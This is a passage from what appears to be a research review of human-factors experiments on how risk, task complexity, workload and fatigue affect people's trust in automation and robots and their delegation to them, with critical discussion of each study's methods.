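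### When a person and a machine disagree

In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) had 40 people choose a military convoy's route using an automated map and a recommendation from a human aide. The potential for an attack varied across three scenarios. At high risk, participants followed the aide less often, and Lyons and Stokes infer that they relied more on the automation. The experiment is often taken as evidence that people turn to automation when risk is high, but participants' stated intentions to rely on each source did not change in the same way.

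Participants in this task used information from a map and an aide to make the decision themselves, rather than choosing whether to hand the job to a machine. The danger came from attackers. At high risk, the aide's advice also contradicted the map's record of past attacks, and the aide gave no reasons. Participants may have followed the map because its evidence was better, and might have done the same with a paper map.

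A follow-up at North Carolina State University, *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, appeared to find the opposite. Pearson, Welk and colleagues asked 126 students to make a single choice among three routes. A map of past bomb sites and enemy territory implicitly favoured one route, an intelligence officer on video recommended another, and neither source favoured the third. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more (standardised coefficient 0.20).

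Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn's *In Automation We Trust?*, a second analysis of the experiment, put the coefficient at 0.23 after also accounting for workload. Perceived risk had no significant relationship with trust in the map.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and recorded which advice people followed, while Pearson and colleagues presented one situation and asked afterwards how risky it felt. The students' risk ratings might reflect their opinion of the officer as much as influence it. Pearson and colleagues found no significant preference for either source in the routes students chose, and no significant link between those choices and perceived risk. They also acknowledge that the map was not true automation, because it did not take over any part of the task.

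Choosing the route that neither source recommended comes closest to doing the task alone. *Leading the Convoy* compared the students with 29 members of special operations forces. The soldiers perceived less risk, with an average rating of 3.14 compared with the students' 4.52, and were significantly more likely to choose the unrecommended route. Experience may have made them both calmer and more confident in their own judgment. But they were also about twice the students' age, and the comparison can't show that perceiving less risk caused their choices.

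### Choosing a robot for a dangerous job

Earlier experiments at the same university dealt directly with robots. In *You Want Me to Use THAT Robot?*, Yagoda (2013) first had 50 people rate the danger of 36 bomb-disposal and surveillance tasks online. They then judged six real ground robots from photographs and specifications. Yagoda used their answers to identify three tasks that suited each robot and three that did not.

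In the main experiment, 329 people saw the same robots with two additions. Star ratings, supposedly from operators, gave each robot a good, middling or poor record, which was meant to raise or lower trust. A supposed official assessment described the operational risk as high or low. Participants rated how effective, useful and easy to use the robot would be for each task, and whether they would use it. Yagoda combined these ratings into one score, shown here for the good and poor records:

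| Robot | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Good record, suited to the task | 339 | 330 |
| Good record, unsuited to the task | 259 | 263 |
| Poor record, suited to the task | 304 | 267 |
| Poor record, unsuited to the task | 240 | 156 |

Higher risk significantly lowered the scores of robots with a poor record but not those of robots with a good one. Similarly, in the delivery game, danger to people mattered far more if the vehicle could fail.

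At low risk, people preferred a robot suited to the job but with a poor record to an unsuited one with a good record. At high risk, they rated the two about equally. Yagoda worries that operators may take a trusted old robot into danger even though it can't do the job. That concern is reasonable, but the ratings don't prove that participants were mistaken. A robot that has the right equipment but often breaks down may be no better than one that lacks it.

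High risk did not significantly raise any of the scores, which it should have done if danger encourages people to send a robot in someone's place. However, the study did not specify what would happen if the participant rejected the robot, and its definition of a mishap covered death, injury, and damage to equipment, property or the environment. Some participants may therefore have pictured a technician approaching a bomb, and others a robot setting one off.

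### Risk can change behaviour without changing trust

A person facing danger may check a machine more carefully without trusting it less. Kohn and colleagues class delegation as an active behaviour that involves taking a risk, and distinguish it from passive reliance. Risk could affect delegation, reliance, or only the trust behind them, so an experiment needs to measure trust and behaviour separately.

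*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) compared low-risk and high-risk drives with 40 people in a driving simulator. The simulated car steered and kept its speed while drivers could watch videos, but they remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time. The low-risk drive had sunny weather. In the high-risk drive, there was heavy rain and poor visibility, the car swerved slightly four times, and half of the driver's payment supposedly depended on how well the drive went.

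On a seven-point scale, trust fell from 5.72 in the low-risk drive to 3.77 in the higher-risk drive. Average takeovers per drive rose from 1.32 to 3.32, and the share of time drivers spent looking at the videos fell from 42 to 27 percent. Everyone did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order should have worked against their result, because trust in automation usually grows with use.

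The swerves made an accident seem more likely, but they were also evidence that the car steered worse, so the changes are hard to attribute to risk alone. Drivers who trusted the car less may have been responding to its performance rather than to the rain or the money.

In an earlier experiment on decision aids that Ebinger and colleagues cite, participants wearing virtual-reality headsets had to diagnose the surrounding atmosphere before crossing a ramp, which could collapse if they got it wrong. People who received a complete automated diagnosis checked it more when the ramp was 70 metres up than when it was half a metre up, but they reported about the same trust at both heights. The aid never made a mistake, so the height made the consequences of an error worse without giving people any reason to think one more likely.

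The distinction between relational and situational risk may explain why the two experiments had different results. The swerving car gave drivers a reason to doubt the partner they depended on, whereas the height changed only the circumstances. This is an interpretation, since neither experiment varied the two kinds of risk independently, but it fits Satterfield's findings. *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation* reports two studies with an autonomous teammate, in which trust fell after people experienced failures in training, but the evidence that higher risk lowered trust was mixed. Huang and colleagues and Sato and colleagues also varied risk, but they varied the demands of the task as well.

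### Causing the danger or taking a person's place in it

These findings could be consistent with each other if perceived risk reduces delegation when the robot might cause harm, but increases it when the robot would take a person's place in danger. The cost comparison supports this explanation, but the experiments test only part of it.

| Study | Who or what was in danger | Alternative to the machine | Result at higher risk |
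|---|---|---|---|
| Liehner and colleagues | Bystanders, in a game | Safe manual delivery | Less delegation |
| Ebinger and colleagues | The driver, in a simulator | Driving by hand | More takeovers |
| Lyons and Stokes | A convoy, in a scenario | A human aide's advice | Less compliance with the aide |
| Pearson and colleagues | A convoy, in a scenario | An officer's advice | More trust in the officer, no clear change in choices |
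| Yagoda | Not specified | Not specified | Lower ratings for robots with a poor record |

The delivery game is good evidence for the first half of the explanation, because the danger to bystanders came from the vehicle, the alternative was safe, and delegation fell sharply. The driving study is also consistent with the first half, although the swerves complicate the result. Lyons and Stokes's experiment doesn't support the second half, because the map did not take anyone's place in the convoy.

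None of these studies varied whether rejecting the machine would put a person in danger. A direct test would keep the robot and its error rate the same and change only the alternative to relying on it. In one condition, the alternative would be steering the robot safely from outside, and in the other, it would be crawling under the slab. The test would also need to vary whether the operator or a colleague would do the crawling, since people may accept a danger for themselves that they would not impose on someone else. Evacuation experiments place the decision-maker in apparent danger, but they test whether people follow a robot, not whether they send one ahead.

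Sending a robot into a void in a collapsed building keeps a searcher out from under the slab but could bring debris down on the survivor. The explanation then predicts opposite effects, and the operator's choice would depend on which danger seemed greater.

Danger to a person may not be enough to make anyone send a robot. In a case Yagoda recounts, Timothy Johns, a US Navy bomb-disposal technician in Baquba, Iraq, answered a call about a possible bomb in a house. He went in himself and found two pipe bombs under the stairwell, and the device exploded as he turned to leave. Asked why he had not used the robot, he said that people had already been walking around the area and that the robot worked only sporadically inside buildings. He had reason both to underestimate the danger and to doubt the robot, and it is unclear from his account which mattered more.

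## Task complexity and mental workload

Two experiments with robots found conflicting effects of task difficulty on trust. In one, people trusted a robot's advice less on complex tasks and acted on it less. In the other, people trusted a robot arm more in the hardest of three conditions. The experimenters made the work harder in different ways, which probably explains much of the conflict.

In *Will you listen to a robot?* (Huang, Rau and Ma, 2021), people picked the longest of eight lines with advice from a robot. When the task was complex, people were less confident, trusted the robot less and were less inclined to change their answer. They also shared more of their losses with the robot. A high-ability robot raised trust and confidence.

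Compliance fell on complex tasks even though people were less sure of themselves. Lee's plant operators used automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, so lower self-confidence should have made people easier to persuade. But trust in the robot also fell, and it may have fallen further than self-confidence did. The confidence that Huang and colleagues measured also rose with the robot's ability, so it may have reflected people's confidence in the final answer, including the robot's advice, and not only in their own ability to judge length.

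People have sensible reasons to discount advice on a hard comparison. The robot has to judge the same lines, so it may also struggle when a person can barely tell two of them apart. The person also can't check the advice at a glance, as they could if one line were plainly longer.

The experiment also varied risk, and people in the high-risk condition trusted the robot less and shared fewer of their gains with it. This agrees with the delivery game, in which people avoided an unreliable vehicle when its errors could hurt someone. A robot that only gives advice cannot face danger in a person's place, so higher stakes are a reason to rely on it only if its judgment is better than the person's.

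### Stacking blocks through an inverted camera

The contrary result comes from a 2024 study in China, in which 54 people built block pyramids with a robot arm. The researchers made the task harder in steps by changing what participants could see. Participants looked directly at the blocks in the easiest condition and saw them only through a camera in the middle one. In the hardest, the camera image was inverted, so movements on the screen no longer matched movements at the table. Participants could override the robot, so leaving it alone was a choice.

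Besides measuring trust, the researchers had people play a dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a reward and the other has to accept the split. Unlike a rating, the game has the advantage of recording what people do, but it measures trust only loosely. Someone who gives the robot a large share may be crediting it for good work, and the giver doesn't have to depend on what the robot does next. The shared gains and losses in the line experiment have the same weakness. Overrides come closer to what the operator at the void has to decide.

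People trusted the robot more in the hardest condition, but the evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, which means a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in twenty if the conditions had no effect on trust. A few participants answering differently could have pushed the p-value above the threshold.

Inverting the picture on the person's screen made the person clumsier but left the robot arm as capable as before, because the arm did not use that screen. In the cost comparison, h falls while r stays the same, which favours the robot.

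Mental load itself probably did not raise trust, since within the hardest condition, the people whose load rose most gained less trust than the others. People may have come to trust the arm more because they noticed it working steadily while they fumbled. Those who struggled most with the picture may have had too little attention left to notice how well the arm was doing. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it would account for why trust rose across the conditions but fell with load within the hardest one.

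### A second task that competes for attention

Having to answer the radio during a search increases an operator's workload without making the search itself harder. Researchers often study this kind of workload in flight simulators. NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which the Army aviators used in a modified form, is a computer program in which people do up to four cockpit tasks at once. An experimenter can make one task harder without changing the automation on another.

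Karpinsky, Chancey and colleagues (2018), in *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace*, had people keep a drifting target centred by hand while an alarm helped them watch a set of gauges. The alarm was 70 percent reliable regardless of how hard the tracking was. When tracking was harder, people looked at the gauges less and trusted the alarm less, giving lower ratings to how well it performed and how it worked, but not to what its designers meant it to do.

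A high workload could reduce people's trust in an alarm before it reduces how often they look at it, or the reverse. In the first of two experiments, a statistical analysis suggested that workload lowered trust, which then reduced looking. The second experiment did not replicate this, and Lee's plant operators checked automation more when they distrusted it. Busy people may instead look at the alarm less because they lack time, see fewer of the occasions when it is right, and so underrate it.

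In 2020 the same laboratory examined whether people had neglected the alarm because nothing happened if they did badly. The researchers recruited 40 people and analysed 38. Everyone tracked the target at two levels of difficulty, again with an alarm that was 70 percent reliable. Half of the participants heard that poor performance would mean repeating the experiment, although the researchers never enforced this. That group reported far more perceived risk, averaging 44 on a scale from 5 to 60, against 30 for the rest. The two groups' trust in how well the alarm performed, also on a scale from 5 to 60, moved in opposite directions:

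| | Easier tracking | Harder tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Low perceived risk | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| High perceived risk | 45.2 | 48.5 |

When tracking was harder, trust was lower at low risk, as in 2018, but higher at high risk. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. It was 4.6 for the difference between the two patterns, which is moderate support. It was only 0.75 for the fall at low risk and 1.88 for the rise at high risk, so neither change is well established on its own.

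It is also doubtful that workload caused this. On a scale from 6 to 126, people rated their workload at 51.7 with harder tracking and 49.8 with easier tracking, and the analysis favoured no difference. Harder tracking required more joystick corrections, which may have kept the hand busier without taking much more thought. It did affect attention somewhat, because after looking at the gauges, people were more likely to look straight back at the tracking task.

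Higher risk lowered trust in the robot that advised people about lines, but raised trust in the alarm when tracking was hard. The stakes were different, and the people with the alarm were also busy with the tracking task. Someone who has a lot to lose and no time to check may want to believe that the alarm is good. This is speculation, but the alarm had not improved, and the researchers found no matching change in how well people performed or how long they looked at the gauges.

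### Telling people which task comes first

Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, tested whether busy people trust the alarm less because they prioritize the tracking task. The researchers added a third task, managing fuel, and set each person a target for tracking error based on their own practice run. One group's strict target was one standard deviation better than their average, so they had to put tracking first. The other group's target was one standard deviation worse, which freed attention for the other tasks.

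This time participants did report a higher workload when the tracking was harder, up from 66 to 77 on the same 6-to-126 scale. Trust in the alarm's performance fell from 45.5 to 40.4 in the relaxed group but averaged 42.8 at both levels of difficulty in the strict group. The researchers had predicted the reverse, that trust would fall in the group that put tracking first. Their analysis covered 34 of the 40 people they recruited, 17 in each group.

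Sato and colleagues argue that trust fell because people who look less at the alarm's work have less information about it and misjudge it. Some of the eye-tracking data fits this explanation. People spent 13 percent of their time looking at the gauges when tracking was easier and 11 percent when it was harder. But the strict group spent only 10 percent of its time looking at them, compared with 14 percent in the relaxed group, and made errors on 11 percent of true alarms, compared with 3 percent. If looking less lowered trust, the strict group should have trusted the alarm less overall, and there was no evidence that it did. People ordered to put tracking first may have blamed those orders, rather than the alarm, when they did badly on the gauges.

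The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Trust in how the alarm worked fell under load, but there was no evidence that the drop differed between the groups. None of the effects appeared on the widely used 12-item trust checklist, which participants also filled in.

The paper also misreports the 2020 experiment. According to its introduction, trust dropped under load when perceived risk was high, but the drop occurred when perceived risk was low.

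In the 2020 and 2022 experiments, the alarm sometimes sounded when there was no fault, but it never missed one. People could safely ignore the gauges while it was silent, so those who looked less were not necessarily checking too little. But when automation can miss faults, people check less well under a heavy workload, as *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) found with 96 people.

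### What pilots said and what they did

The alarm experiments measured trust, and use of the automation was mostly a secondary question. Ranes and colleagues recorded use directly. Their Army aviators complied more when their workload was higher, which seems to be the opposite of what one would expect if trust had fallen.

The software showed a prompt when performance on a task dropped below a set level. An aviator who saw one was therefore already doing badly at that task, and the automation was likely to do better, so accepting was reasonable whatever the aviator thought of the automation. Ranes and colleagues describe accepting as a practical way to manage limited attention. It may also have saved the aviators a decision, because accepting takes less thought than working out whether the automation is needed. In that case, busy people would accept bad prompts as readily as good ones. The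 study cannot show whether they do, because every prompt followed a real drop in performance.

Unprompted delegation depended instead on the kind of task. The aviators most often delegated target tracking and resource management, which need constant adjustment. Communications and system monitoring need only an occasional response, so delegating them saves less work. Steering a robot through rubble also needs constant adjustment, while an operator waiting for a victim alert has to respond only occasionally.

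Automation tended to stay on longer when aviators had switched it on unprompted. Delegation had a coefficient of 0.309 in predicting time under automation, compared with 0.193 for compliance. The researchers think it matters that aviators made the choice themselves, but there are simpler possible explanations. Prompts came only after performance had slipped, which left less of the five-minute trial for the automation to run, and the tasks that aviators chose to delegate were the ones that benefit from continuous automation.

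The aviators' use of the automation did not differ significantly between 70 and 90 percent reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both good enough, but they may also not have noticed the difference. The researchers set reliability by adjusting how quickly the automation responded and how far performance could drift, and each aviator had five minutes and four tasks in which to detect the change. In the delivery game, a display showed the vehicle's past errors, and delegation rose steeply with reliability. That game covered a wider range of reliability and players made one decision at a time, but the contrast still suggests that busy people respond to a robot's error rate mainly when someone shows it to them.

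Neither of the aviators' trust questionnaires predicted their use of the automation, but aviators who reported a greater general propensity to trust automation also reported more trust after using it (p = 0.047).

The gap between trust and use may be partly due to how the study measured trust. Aviators completed the trust checklist once per trial, for the automation as a whole, but their decisions differed from task to task. A single score could not have explained why an aviator delegated tracking but not communications. The same 12-item checklist also did not detect the effect of load in the priority experiment.

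But other studies find that, under load, people's use of automation does not always match their trust in it. In a simulated flight task with automation that was 50 or 90 percent reliable, *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018) found that reliability affected how well people monitored, while their trust had little effect. *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (Ahmad, Bernotat and colleagues, 2019) cites two experiments. In one, people under high load kept relying on a system although they trusted it less. In the other, trust fell as workload rose, and people preferred to do the work manually.

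People may trust a machine less and still use it more, because those with no attention to spare may leave it in charge whatever they think of it. The drop in trust in the alarm experiments therefore does not show that busy people would use an alarm or a robot less, and the aviators' greater compliance does not show that busy people trust automation more.

### Experiments with physical robots

Ahmad and colleagues measured the mental load of 40 people playing a memory game with a robot in the room. The players turned over markers to find matching pairs and could ask the robot where the matching marker was. The robot was either Husky, a wheeled industrial robot, or Pepper, a humanoid, and it gave wrong help either 3 or 50 percent of the time. Special glasses recorded pupil size, which increases with mental effort. Among the 26 players with usable recordings, those with more peaks in pupil size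 tended to trust the robot less afterwards (correlation of −0.41).

The researchers measured load but did not vary it, so the correlation has several possible explanations. They also counted peaks without adjusting for game length. A player who remembered the markers badly would have played longer, accumulated more peaks, and perhaps thought less of a robot that had not helped enough. The robot's error rate had no significant effect on trust, but with only five to eight usable players in each combination of robot and error rate, the researchers could have missed even a large effect.

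Recent experiments mostly vary how much the robot does and measure the person's workload. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Bristol used a robot arm in Genoa to swab a surface, as workers do when checking for contamination in a nuclear plant. Average workload on the NASA-TLX scale, which runs from 0 to 100, was 52 with a joystick, 43 with a touchscreen, and 31 when the person clicked once and supervised the arm as it repeated a stored movement.

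*Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 participants who used a robotic arm to place objects while also doing a monitoring task. Their workload averaged 32.5 when they steered the arm with a joystick and 18.3 when they supervised it with the help of eye tracking. The monitoring task also slowed them less, on average, when they supervised the arm.

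The Army aviators, by contrast, performed better with more automation but did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation, which replaced some of the work it saved them. The swabbing experiment required less checking because the arm repeated a known movement on an unchanging surface. García Cárdenas and colleagues included the one-click mode only to show how low workload could go, since real decontamination requires decisions during the task. A void in a collapsed building is even less predictable, so automation would probably reduce a robot operator's workload less there.

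More autonomy might lower load and raise trust independently, or one change might cause the other. To distinguish these possibilities, *Exploring the Effects of Shared Autonomy on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024) had people guide a hand controller along a path while tapping a rhythm on a keyboard. The swabbing experiment cannot distinguish them because its trust index is a statistical model's estimate, not a rating. The model uses task performance and bodily signals such as skin conductance. The load index also uses bodily signals, so the two indices could move together even if people's trust never changed.

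High workload can also interrupt manual control. In *Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies Under Diverse Task Objectives and Constraints* (2026), operators reported more mental demand in one of four tasks than in the others, and they spent a significantly larger share of that task giving the robot no commands. Such pauses are harmless if the robot is standing on firm ground, but they delay help if someone is waiting in the rubble. This delay is one drawback of refusing to delegate when overloaded.

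Some of the load in a rescue comes from working with colleagues. Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, had eight pairs of people search a simulated nuclear plant. One person flew a drone and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. They had to find and shut off a radiation source, then locate a rescue dummy and bring it out. When partners sat together and shared a display, workload averaged 38.2 and a mission took 293 seconds. When they worked in separate places with the same display, robots and task, workload rose to 57.7 and the mission took 352 seconds. Partners who could no longer see each other had to say what they had previously conveyed with a glance or gesture.

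That increase of almost 20 points is about as large as the difference between the joystick and one-click modes in the swabbing experiment. The comparison is rough because the two studies differed in task and participants. Still, a team that places its operators far apart could lose much of the reduction in workload that a more autonomous robot brings.

Fewer experiments vary workload directly, and these tend not to let people choose whether to hand over work. *Workload Intensity in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) varied the intensity of the work and examined stress and efficiency. Panagou, Sileo and Fruggiero (2026), in *Experimental study on human–robot collaborative assembly*, studied workload and work quality, and found that the time demands of working with the robot contributed to workload and stress. In a manufacturing experiment with 48 people and a heavy-load robot, time pressure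 had no effect on trust, but system failures lowered it. When people working with a robot arm saw it move faster, their workload increased but their trust stayed the same.

Those last two results qualify the findings of the alarm experiments, since they show that workload or time pressure does not always lower trust. People may judge a large machine in front of them mainly by whether it fails. It is also easier to notice that a robot arm has stopped than to notice that a small on-screen alarm was right.

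### Whose performance suffers, and can the person still check?

Much of the disagreement among these studies might be explained by whose performance suffers when the work gets harder, and whether the person can still check the machine. If only the person does worse, the machine becomes better by comparison, and people should depend on it more. If the machine also does worse, or people can no longer tell how well it is doing, they should trust it less.

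| Experiment | What got harder | Did the machine's job get harder? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The judgment itself | Probably | Less trust, fewer changed answers |
| Block stacking, 2024 | Seeing the blocks | No | More trust, by a narrow margin |
| Karpinsky and colleagues | A separate task | No | Less trust, less looking |
| Alarm with a price for failure, 2020 | A separate task | No | Less trust at low risk, more at high risk |
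| Sato and colleagues | A separate task | No | Less trust in the alarm's performance, but only with a relaxed tracking target |
| Ranes and colleagues | The flight tasks, during some stretches of each trial | Unclear | More compliance at higher self-reported load |

The line and block experiments fit this explanation best. Hard comparisons are probably hard for the robot too, and they prevent the person from verifying its advice. An inverted picture handicaps only the person, which is a reason to rely on the robot, but it also makes the robot harder to check, which is a reason not to. The explanation does not predict which effect should be stronger. The most heavily loaded people gained less trust, which suggests that checking mattered, although nobody measured how well they could check.

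In the 2018 alarm experiments, the person's job got harder while the machine's stayed the same, which on its own should have raised trust in the alarm. Trust fell instead, so the explanation has to be that people were less able to check the alarm. The priority experiment weakens that explanation, because the group that looked at the gauges least showed no drop in its trust in the alarm's performance. Neither the relative difficulty of the two jobs nor people's ability to check explains why the threat of repeating the session should reverse the effect of harder tracking.

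The aviators seem to fit the first consideration, since they accepted help when they were struggling. However, their result concerns use, while most of the other results concern trust. Trust and use can move in opposite directions under load, so a rule that explains one does not necessarily explain the other.

Because the explanation involves two considerations that can cancel out, it can be made to fit almost any result afterwards. It is more useful for identifying two things to find out about a new task than for predicting the result. Ratings of "complex" tasks in general do not supply that information. In *The influence of task complexity on acceptance and trust in human-robot interaction*, Wagner-Hartl, Schmid and Gleichauf had 71 people rate four imagined industrial scenarios of increasing complexity. The ratings differed between levels, but each level was also a different scenario,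 so something other than complexity could have caused the differences.

An experimenter could separate the two considerations with a simulated robot search. In one condition, only the operator's picture would be blurred, which would handicap the person but not the robot. In the other, the robot's sensors would be blurred too. Half of the operators in each condition would also get a clear view from a second camera, placed so that they could check the robot's work but not use the view to steer. The experiment would have to record handovers as well as trust. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines whether load interferes with some of the ways people update their trust from trial to trial but not others.

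At the void, a patchy radio link would freeze the operator's video but wouldn't affect a robot that navigates with its own sensors. Thick dust could block both the camera and the robot's sensors. The operator may experience both problems as a bad picture and a hard job, but only the bad link makes the robot the better searcher. Even then, the frozen video that makes steering difficult would also keep the operator from seeing the branch that the robot missed.

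## Fatigue and sleep loss

Many people expect tired operators to rely too much on machines. Ranjana Mehta, an engineer who studies fatigue in people working with robots, said in Labroots (2022) that tired people become less vigilant and trust automation too much. The expectation is plausible because checking a robot takes effort, and tired people have less to spare.

The compensatory control model, which the psychologist Robert Hockey set out in 1997, makes the prediction less obvious. According to the model, tired or stressed people work harder to protect the goals they consider most important and let less important ones slip. They may also switch to easier methods, such as looking at fewer readings. A tired person's performance on the main task can therefore look normal even though they are working harder, using easier methods or neglecting other tasks.

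The model does not predict whether tired people will keep checking. They would be expected to stop if they treat checking as optional, but not if they consider it part of the main task. In earlier experiments, people who had missed a night's sleep still diagnosed faults well but gathered less information while monitoring the system, which suggests that they treated checking as optional.

### Checking an aid after 20 hours awake

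A Berlin experiment published in 2011 found the opposite. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that automatically kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within limits. When a part such as a valve failed, an alarm came on, and the student had to identify the cause and order the right repair. The repair took a minute, during which someone or something had to control the affected part of the system.

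An automated aid offered a diagnosis of each fault. For half of the students, it also carried out all the remaining steps once the student confirmed. The readings needed to verify a diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, so the researchers could count how many each student checked.

Each student completed two sessions a week apart, one from 10 am to 2 pm and one from 4 am to 8 am after more than 20 hours awake. Half of them did the night session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, and the aid was available only in the middle three. The aid correctly diagnosed 36 faults in a row across the two sessions, then gave its only wrong diagnosis near the end of the second. Sixteen students encountered this error by day and the other 16 at night.

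| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated sleepiness, from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Needed readings checked before ordering a repair | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The sleepy students checked more and were less likely to follow the wrong advice. The extra three seconds are weak evidence of care, since sleepy people also do most things more slowly, but slowness can't explain why they opened more readings. Checking also seems to have protected people. Among those who encountered the error during the day, the seven who followed the wrong advice had looked at an average of 61.5 percent of the readings they needed for that fault, while the nine who caught the error had looked at all of them. The seven had checked less and less as the session went on.

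The researchers suggest two reasons for the extra care. The students may have known they were impaired and tried to make up for it, or they may have clicked through the readings to stay awake. People who check to stay awake would have less reason to do so during a rescue that is busy enough to keep them alert.

The result is striking but rests on very few students. The researchers' own test gave a p-value below 0.02. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives about 0.04. That value would have been 0.11 if one more student had followed the wrong diagnosis at night. Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, so nobody knows how they would have treated a second.

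The conditions also favoured checking. The researchers had told the students that the aid was imperfect and warned them to verify its diagnoses, which probably made checking part of the main task. The workload was fairly light, and the students had to get through only one night. They could not choose whether to use the aid, so the experiment measured compliance and complacency but not delegation.

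*Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, a 2015 NASA-funded study by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, used the same simulation to test whether the time of day alone has this effect. The researchers tested 49 people at either 5 am or 5 pm, without keeping anyone awake beforehand. The morning group checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, the morning group took more steps to verify it than they had with a correct one, while the afternoon group took no more than usual.

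This time the extra checking didn't help. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, only 17 percent of repairs were correct on average, and the two groups did not differ significantly. When the aid later became unavailable, 66 percent were correct. People therefore did much better with no advice than with bad advice, although by then they had also had more practice.

Differences in training may explain why checking helped in the Berlin study but not in Clegg and colleagues'. The Berlin students practised for four hours and passed a test before the experiment. Clegg and colleagues' participants had 30 to 40 minutes of instruction and a five-minute practice run. Checking the right readings helps little if the operator can't interpret them. A tired operator at the void could likewise replay the robot's video of a branch and still not recognise a survivor under dust.

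### What the extra care costs

The Berlin students stayed vigilant at night, but they rated their effort and workload higher than by day. While dealing with faults, they also had to click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute. By day they responded faster when they had the aid, but at night they became slower over time even with it. Their performance on another side task, recording carbon dioxide levels every minute, did not noticeably decline. These results mostly fit Hockey's model, because the students protected the main task and neglected part of the rest.

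A second drawback appeared in the last block, when the students had to diagnose and manage faults without the aid. Those who had used the more automated aid identified faults more slowly at night than by day, while those who had received only diagnoses had no more trouble at night. While it was available, the more automated aid had protected performance better, and its users had identified faults as quickly at night as by day. It seems to have helped sleepy students most but left them less ready to work without it. The statistical evidence is borderline, however, with p = 0.05 for the time to identify faults and a weaker result for how long oxygen stayed outside its limits.

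Fatigue can change the choice between delegating and doing the task alone by making monitoring take more attention, even if the operator monitors as well as before. In the earlier example, the total loss was 7 for delegating and 10 for steering by hand. Suppose fatigue leaves the operator's chance of catching a robot error at 0.8 but doubles the attention this takes, from 4 to 8. The loss from delegating rises to 11, so steering by hand is slightly better. But if fatigue also lowers the operator's own chance of searching correctly from 0.95 to below 0.94, delegating is better again. The Berlin result suggests that this chance would be lowest just after a highly automated robot hands the search back.

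Clegg and colleagues also had 47 people perform the simultaneous cockpit tasks of NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Performance on most of the work was no worse at 5 am than at 5 pm, but people noticed a red warning light 64 percent of the times it appeared in the early morning, compared with 85 percent in the afternoon. This drop occurred only when the tracking task was difficult.

The light was one of three signals to watch for, and the researchers tested many other measures, so one significant result could be due to chance. But the result appeared where Hockey's model would predict it. People had earlier rated the monitoring task as boring and low priority, and difficult tracking left them little attention for it.

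Together, the two tasks suggest that tired people check carefully when checking is their main job but carelessly when it is a side job. That would explain why sleepiness increased checking of the life-support aid but reduced detection of the light, and it might help explain why fatigue predicted missed automation failures in an air traffic study. This remains a guess because none of these experiments varied the priority of checking. If it is right, a tired operator who only supervises the robot may do it well, while one who is mainly coordinating a team by radio may hardly look at the robot.

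### Trust and confidence after 24 hours awake

Sleep loss can also affect trust and use differently. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied military personnel trained to look for threats on the seabed. Participants searched sonar images in which software had circled objects that might be the main target, and they accepted or rejected each cue. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, both at constant rates.

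Smith and colleagues analysed the 36 participants, out of 41, who they could confirm had stayed awake for the whole period of about 24 hours. Everyone searched at 7 am, 6 pm, 12:30 am and 7 am the next day. One of the first two sessions had no cues and the other served as the rested comparison, in an order that varied by participant.

| | Rested | 12:30 am | 7 am next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated sleepiness, from 1 to 9 | about 4 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
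| Main targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Correct cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Trust in the cues, from 1 to 7 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

Trust fell while use stayed about the same. The data were about ten times more likely if the rejection of correct cues did not change across sessions than if it did. For the acceptance of wrong cues, the Bayes factor was 1.01, so the data are inconclusive about whether people changed. Still, the averages give no sign that sleepy people accepted wrong cues more readily.

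It is uncertain whether fatigue caused the fall in trust. All participants saw more of the software's mistakes as they became more tired, and the mistakes alone could have lowered their trust. Smith and colleagues argue against this explanation because participants' ratings of their familiarity with the software did not change. That argument is weak, since someone can feel equally familiar with a system while finding more reasons to doubt it. Smith and colleagues also concede in their conclusion that repeated use may have contributed.

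The study also cannot show that the cues protected tired people's performance, because nobody searched without them at night. Rested people found 79 percent of the main targets with or without the cues. In the group's earlier research, trained personnel also kept up their performance through a similar night without cues. Smith and colleagues think performance more likely held up because of expertise and practice than because of the cues. Participants also finished faster as the night went on, taking 73 minutes in the last session compared with 103 when rested, perhaps because they had learned the task or wanted it to be over.

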